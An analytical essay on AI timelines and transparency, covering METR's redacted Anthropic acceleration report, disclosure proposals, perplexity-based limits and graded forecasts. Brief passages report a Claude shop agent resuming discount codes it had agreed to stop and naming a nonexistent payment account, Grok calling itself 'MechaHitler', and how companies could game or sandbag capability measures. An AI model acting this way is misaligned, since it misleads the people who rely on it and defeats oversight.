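METR's report is the best recent test of how much outsiders can learn about a company that cooperates. METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. It also assessed whether this could continue, which matters more for timelines. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

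Readers can't judge that conclusion because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the obstacles, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They know METR looked for an obstacle that would stop the acceleration and found none, but not which obstacles it considered most serious or how close Anthropic might be to them. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speed-up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

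Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding to the report, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said the details of what drives the speed-up were withheld because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

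The second is a good reason to withhold a training method that competitors could copy, but it is weaker for information that would help the public judge the risk without helping anyone build AI. A second independent group could also examine the evidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, without publishing secrets. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the public would learn something even if the two groups disagreed.

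METR had some protection against misleading redactions. It could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. It used that right, so readers at least know that most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing.

A report without redactions can leave out just as much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found no redactions it needed to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

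Some of the information that changed people's minds in November was already public. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated about six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. Many forecasters seem to have discounted such statements until METR's report came out. That was reasonable up to a point, because a company can benefit from appearing to accelerate. METR's confirmation was valuable partly because METR did not have that financial incentive.

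### Ways to show outsiders more

Nearly all of the 25 researchers favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One concern was that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Transparency doesn't require anyone to choose the right number in advance, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the information.

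Cotra wants companies to regularly disclose the best scores any of their internal models have achieved, and how much of their code AI both writes and reviews. Publishing scores on a fixed schedule would reveal a growing gap between private and public models, because companies couldn't hold the scores back until they had a product to announce. The code figure would show how much code is produced without people writing or checking it. The usual figure, the share AI writes, is less informative because it can be high even when people still check everything.

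Both figures have weaknesses. Publishing high internal scores might push competitors to race, and a company could train its models for the tests. A low figure for AI review wouldn't prove that people were in control, because a person can approve code without really reading it. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Confidential reporting to a government would keep the figures from competitors. Toner and colleagues describe a system in which officials receive detailed figures and the public gets a general summary. In the United States, companies could share the figures voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the government could demand them under laws such as the Defense Production Act. But the workshop report warns that strict legal requirements could make companies more careful about what they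 share, for example by giving their lawyers more say. Some workshop participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. A law might also keep requiring companies to report a measure after it stopped being useful.

If reporting were secret, the public would have to rely on officials to act. In *AI 2027*, government officials sit on the committee that sees the evidence of deception, and the committee votes to keep using the AI. A government trying to stay ahead of a rival might also prefer that the public not know how fast AI was advancing.

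Outside auditors could tell the public whether a company's statements were true without publishing the evidence. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR planned to regularly assess each AI company, instead of each model, for the risk of losing control of its AI, and wanted to combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. This would require few staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic took four people 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks if they worked on it full-time. At that rate, assessing five companies four times a year would take 880 person-weeks, or about 19 full-time staff. Access is harder to arrange than staffing, because METR could examine Anthropic only after the company invited it. Anthropic has separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which McCandlish says is part of its commitment to slowing the pace of AI development.

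If a company didn't want outsiders to know, its employees might be the only source. But most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and automating AI research isn't illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) includes protections designed for employees of leading AI companies. Toner and colleagues think such protections would matter most in extreme cases. The protections are less useful for measuring a trend, since an employee who sees one team's work may not know how fast the whole company is moving.

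Other legal duties reveal little about automated research. When Toner and colleagues wrote in January, neither the California law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI focused on such research. The EU's AI Act might not apply to a model that a company used only internally and outside Europe. Securities law has revealed more in at least one case, since Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But such filings are for investors, so they cover what could affect the value of the shares and may omit things a government needs to know.

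### One number for every company

Outsiders could use these disclosures more easily if every company reported the same measure. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

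A language model gives a probability to each word (or part of a word) that might come next. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

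Perplexity has some advantages for outsiders. It doesn't run out of difficult questions as ordinary tests do, and a company could report it without explaining how it trained the model. But companies' figures would be comparable only if they all used the same text and counted words the same way. The text would also have to be new, because a model that had memorised it would predict it almost perfectly.

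On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its AI became far more capable at research.

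A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse on tests, when they usually want them to look as good as possible. A company could cheat by adjusting its model to predict ordinary text badly while still working well for its researchers. An auditor could catch this only by testing the version the company actually uses, which is the hardest for outsiders to see.

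## How earlier lists of signs have fared

Any agreed limit on AI would depend on people being able to tell when AI had passed it. Earlier lists of signs give some idea of how hard that is, because several are now old enough to check.

### Newman's nine signs

On 6 January 2025 Steve Newman published a list of signs in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, also published as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He based the list largely on his fast scenario, the quickest path to AGI he could take seriously.

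One passage in that scenario describes late 2026 quite well. In it, companies can train AI on data that AI has generated, so they need little besides enough chips. AI designs, runs and evaluates most of the experiments. For a while it is far better than people at self-contained maths and coding problems but still weak at setting a research agenda, and the companies rush to overcome this weakness.

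The rest of the scenario needs breakthroughs, such as AI that learns on the job, and Newman had no clear idea how anyone would make some of them quickly. He based his earliest date for AGI on how often breakthroughs happen. He counted one major breakthrough in the roughly 22 months between GPT-4 and o3, an early reasoning model. He thought AGI needed several more, so he expected it to take at least twice that long after o3, or until about September 2028.

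If AI was on this path, he expected major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

| Sign | Verdict in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that extends beyond maths and code | Partly met | Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but newer models did no better than chance at judging research proposals |
| Work beyond the chat window | Partly met | Leading agents failed more than a third of ShellBench's everyday tasks |
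| Robustness to trickery | Cannot be judged | A well-documented failure dates from early 2025, before today's models |
| Widespread agents | Met in programming only | Web browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users |
| Long tasks in real use | Met inside AI companies | OpenAI's agents finish 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours |
| Adoption beyond enthusiasts | Partly met | Revenue has soared, but agents don't yet adapt to a job as a new employee would |
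| Larger models | Cannot be judged | Companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs |
| Rising capital spending | Met | Five companies have committed more than $3 trillion |
| One breakthrough a year | Cannot be judged | Companies keep new methods secret |

Capital spending is the clearest success, though a boom is weak evidence for any timeline.

The evidence on reasoning misled people at first. Newman wrote that it would point to a slower timeline if o3's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, looked less impressive once details emerged, and it soon did. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the score. Yet AI's ability in mathematics turned out to be real. In a footnote, Newman quoted a remark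 that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. AI has now solved the hypothesis with a mathematician's help, but agents still make mistakes in everyday tasks, such as recommending paying the same bill twice.

Outside programming, agents have spread slowly. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that a shopping feature OpenAI tested with Walmart had underwhelming results. Walmart did better with a chatbot in its own app. About half of the app's users have tried it, and their average orders are 35% larger than other customers'. But people who already planned to buy more may be more likely to use the chatbot, and a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions is far less independent than the agents Newman had in mind.

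Two of the signs are hard to judge because of secrecy. Newman wanted to see a larger model that was impressively better in many areas at once, preferably by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Newman also looked for breakthroughs, in the form of a fundamentally new technique every year, though a footnote allowed for ordinary improvements that crossed some hidden threshold. Claude Mythos Preview's leap in ability might count under the footnote, but only Anthropic knows whether it involved a new technique.

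Two years later, only one of the nine signs has clearly been met. Newman said that slow and unreliable progress on several of them would be strong evidence that AGI was not imminent. But the list leaves out the speed-up of AI research, which he thought outsiders probably wouldn't be able to see. Outsiders can now see part of it in METR's report, which suggests a much shorter timeline than the list does.

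The two results are compatible. Newman's definition of AGI covers nearly all economic activity, so most of his signs are about ordinary work.

### What readers disputed, and what Newman wrote later

One reader asked Newman to imagine that by January 2027 AI had made an AI company's researchers as productive as if they all worked ten times as fast. The reader gave this about a 20% chance, and thought companies could achieve it by scaling up existing methods, without the breakthroughs Newman was waiting for.

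Another reader doubted that AI could do more than double researchers' productivity, because experiments need chips, which were already fully in use, and senior researchers have to choose which ideas to try on a large model. This reader added that companies had plenty of money to hire more engineers if a shortage were holding them back. The first reader replied that no company could hire good engineers who worked ten times as fast, around the clock, for almost nothing.

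Cotra's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the event with a 20% chance has roughly happened. If so, the second reader was wrong about productivity but partly right about chips, since Cotra estimates that software improved only two to three times as fast when researchers worked ten times as fast. The second reader also complained that language models had never produced an innovation and were much less reliable than people. The first complaint no longer holds after the mathematics results, but Narayanan's measurements suggest that the second is still partly true.

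Newman became more doubtful about agents during 2025. In Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025), he described a Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for a month. Customers repeatedly talked it into discounts and free goods. It agreed to stop offering discount codes but resumed within days, and it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. In another project, GPT-5 had a week to complete as many computer games as it could. It spent the week playing Minesweeper badly and trying to share a spreadsheet of the scores. Newman concluded that capable real-world agents were still years away.

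By 2026 he was arguing about revenue. In the comments on his Second Thoughts review of *AI 2027*, he put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion a year. He called this extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but extraordinarily low for one as capable as the test scores implied. He thought the gap was consistent with AI that is better at tests than at real jobs and hard to fit into a business. Lifland read the same number differently, and thought such difficulties should count for little beside the growth in revenue.

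Newman also wrote in the review that the fast and slow views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that no earlier evidence could then help decide between them, and Newman changed the sentence to say that the predictions don't differ *much*. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before strong AGI, but worries that people will ignore it because none of it will be conclusive.

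### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because many of its predictions have numbers and dates. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the story's predictions through the end of 2025 with what had happened. For each quantity, the group calculated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the predicted pace. A change that took twelve months instead of the predicted six would have a pace of 50%.

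Overall, the group estimated a pace of about 65%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first so that computing power would not dominate the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | Slightly early, at about $20 billion |
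| Computing power keeps growing fast | Mostly on time, except perhaps the largest training run |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | Late: OpenAI reached this value by October |
| The best score on SWE-Bench rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | Late: it reached only 74.5% |
| AI speeds up AI research noticeably more than at the start of the year | Apparently very late, at 17% of the expected pace |
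| Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Wrong: the gap was two months at most |

The 17% is misleading because the group had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, when they were writing the story. Suppose parents expect a child to grow from 120 to 126 centimetres in a year, then discover that their tape measure was wrong, and that the child was 116 centimetres tall at the start and is 121 now. Measured from 120, the child has grown one centimetre, or 17% of the expected six, but the actual growth is five. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in the comments on Second Thoughts that most of their error came from a wrong starting estimate like this.

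Time horizons had a similar problem. They had grown at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the group's published chart. The two figures differed because the chart contained an error.

The descriptive predictions were mostly accurate. Agents became useful for coding but did not catch on as personal assistants. Other descriptions took more judgement to grade. The story predicted that chatbots would stop producing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own, so it is unclear whether the prediction failed.

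One of the *AI 2027* team says in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly their 80th percentile for speed, so they saw only about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is therefore consistent with what they expected.

Since February the order has almost reversed. The speed-up of AI research had seemed furthest behind, but in November Lifland and colleagues put it about five months ahead of the story. Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo now says the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". Revenue has also stayed ahead. The story has the leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic was already at $47 billion in May.

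Time horizons have fallen behind the forecast, though. A typical run at the story's pace has AI succeeding 80% of the time at 120-hour coding tasks (about three working weeks) by the end of 2026. METR's results imply about 7 hours for public models, which is about 15 months behind at the latest doubling time. Either AI can speed up research a great deal without being dependable on long tasks, or one of the two measurements is badly wrong. Anyone following only one of them would have misjudged how the forecast was doing.

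### How well forecasters have done

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts for the coming year from 421 survey respondents, many of them early in their AI careers.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
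| SWE-Bench | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted test scores well, except on Cybench, but did much worse on real-world outcomes. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group still underestimated AI revenue by almost half. Some of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI thinks most of it arose because respondents didn't imagine such fast growth.

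Earlier forecasters had underestimated test scores too. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. But the participants greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

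The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has had a similar surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and the proof came a year after the paper. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance over 15 years would mean about 6% in the first year. One early success doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated, but it fits a pattern of underestimating AI in mathematics.

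Even AI specialists were surprised by developments in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

Forecasters' accuracy about 2025 gives little guidance on whose AGI timelines to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about how much the tests mean. Nine in ten of the forecasters expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison is weak evidence about people like Narayanan, who think in terms of many decades. In the 2022 tournament, which included a wider range of opinion, short-term accuracy had almost no relationship to beliefs about the risk of human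 extinction, though the tournament didn't test forecasts of AGI's arrival in the same way.

A forecast can also get nearly everything right except the date. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing AI with biological systems such as the human brain, then estimated when companies would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with correctly predicting that more computing power would drive progress, which many critics disputed at the time. But its forecast centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten considers about 20 years too late.

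A forecaster who correctly estimates how much effective computing power AGI needs can still be wrong by a decade about when it will arrive, just by misjudging how fast the supply grows. If AGI needs a million times more than we have, it is 20 years away with the supply doubling every year, but 10 years away with the supply quadrupling.

Good short-term forecasts are useful for what they predict directly, such as next year's test scores, but we can't use them to decide whose date for AGI to believe.

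### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest five things to watch rather than predicting a date. Most of the five bear on a particular disagreement. Scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems help to show whether current methods could lead to AGI. Automation of AI research bears on how suddenly AI could improve, and AI's economic value bears on how fast it spreads. The cost of training runs bears on whether larger models keep getting better. The fifth, ability in sensitive areas such as hacking and biology, matters for security on any timeline.

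These indicators go out of date quickly. The RAND review states in its table that the best models remained well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test meant to resist memorisation, but reports in an earlier chapter that a Google model had scored about 85% by February 2026.

The review also gives two examples of triggers, meaning results that should make governments revise any plan that assumes a long timeline. The first is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks without help. The second is AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

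The first trigger looks close if METR's tasks are the standard. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and METR's 27-hour horizon would reach that around May 2027 at its latest rate of growth. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the date moves to about the end of 2027. OpenAI's real research tasks give a much later date, with OpenAI's agents reaching 80 hours at 50% success around the end of 2028 at the recent rate. Naam argues that such data from inside companies should replace forecasts based on tests. But the trigger only requires AI to "demonstrate the capacity" for such projects, so one impressive success might be enough, and somebody could argue that AI has already had one.

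Whether the second trigger has been passed depends even more on the measure. The head of Anthropic's coding product said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Observer reports. OpenAI's 46% success rate covers only tasks of two to four hours, and Google DeepMind's figures show AI making about 12% of code changes alone. None of these figures quite measures the share of research that AI has automated. At least one company passed the trigger long ago if only writing code counts, but probably none has if AI must also choose the research and judge the results.

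The review recommends using such thresholds to start a reassessment and warns against letting them set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, mastered tests that were supposed to last for years and gained users at record speed, and none of these events alone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

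Reassessing is sensible, but it can also lead to more argument. METR's report on Anthropic would have been a good occasion to reassess. In late November, Mother Jones reported that requirements for independent auditing were still slowly taking shape, and that access for groups like METR was up to the companies.

### Clear signs and ambiguous ones

The easiest signs to judge were amounts that companies have to count anyway, such as revenue and capital spending, followed by scores on a named test. These signs have done little to settle the argument about timelines.

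Signs that depended on a word such as "widespread" or "breakthrough" were much harder to judge, and so were claims that could be read in two ways. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, marks him down for predicting that the best AI would remain secret. By the scorecard's own account, this is still true of the very best models, but it grades a broader version of the claim because his policy advice depended on it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with a forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The forecast seemed to have failed after AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, but on closer inspection the result was ambiguous.

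The speed-up of AI research was the most informative sign and among the hardest to measure. Estimates of the speed-up changed when forecasters corrected their starting point, and again when METR gained access to a company's private data. A trigger based on it would need to specify the starting point, the method and who gets to check the result.

Better wording can make some of the vaguer signs testable. Newman hoped for a breakthrough that would let AI keep learning, which is hard to recognise from outside. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that within a year an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model. The publication has had 33 clear successes in 69 graded forecasts, so this one may well fail, but a company that kept records of its agent's mistakes could test it in a month.
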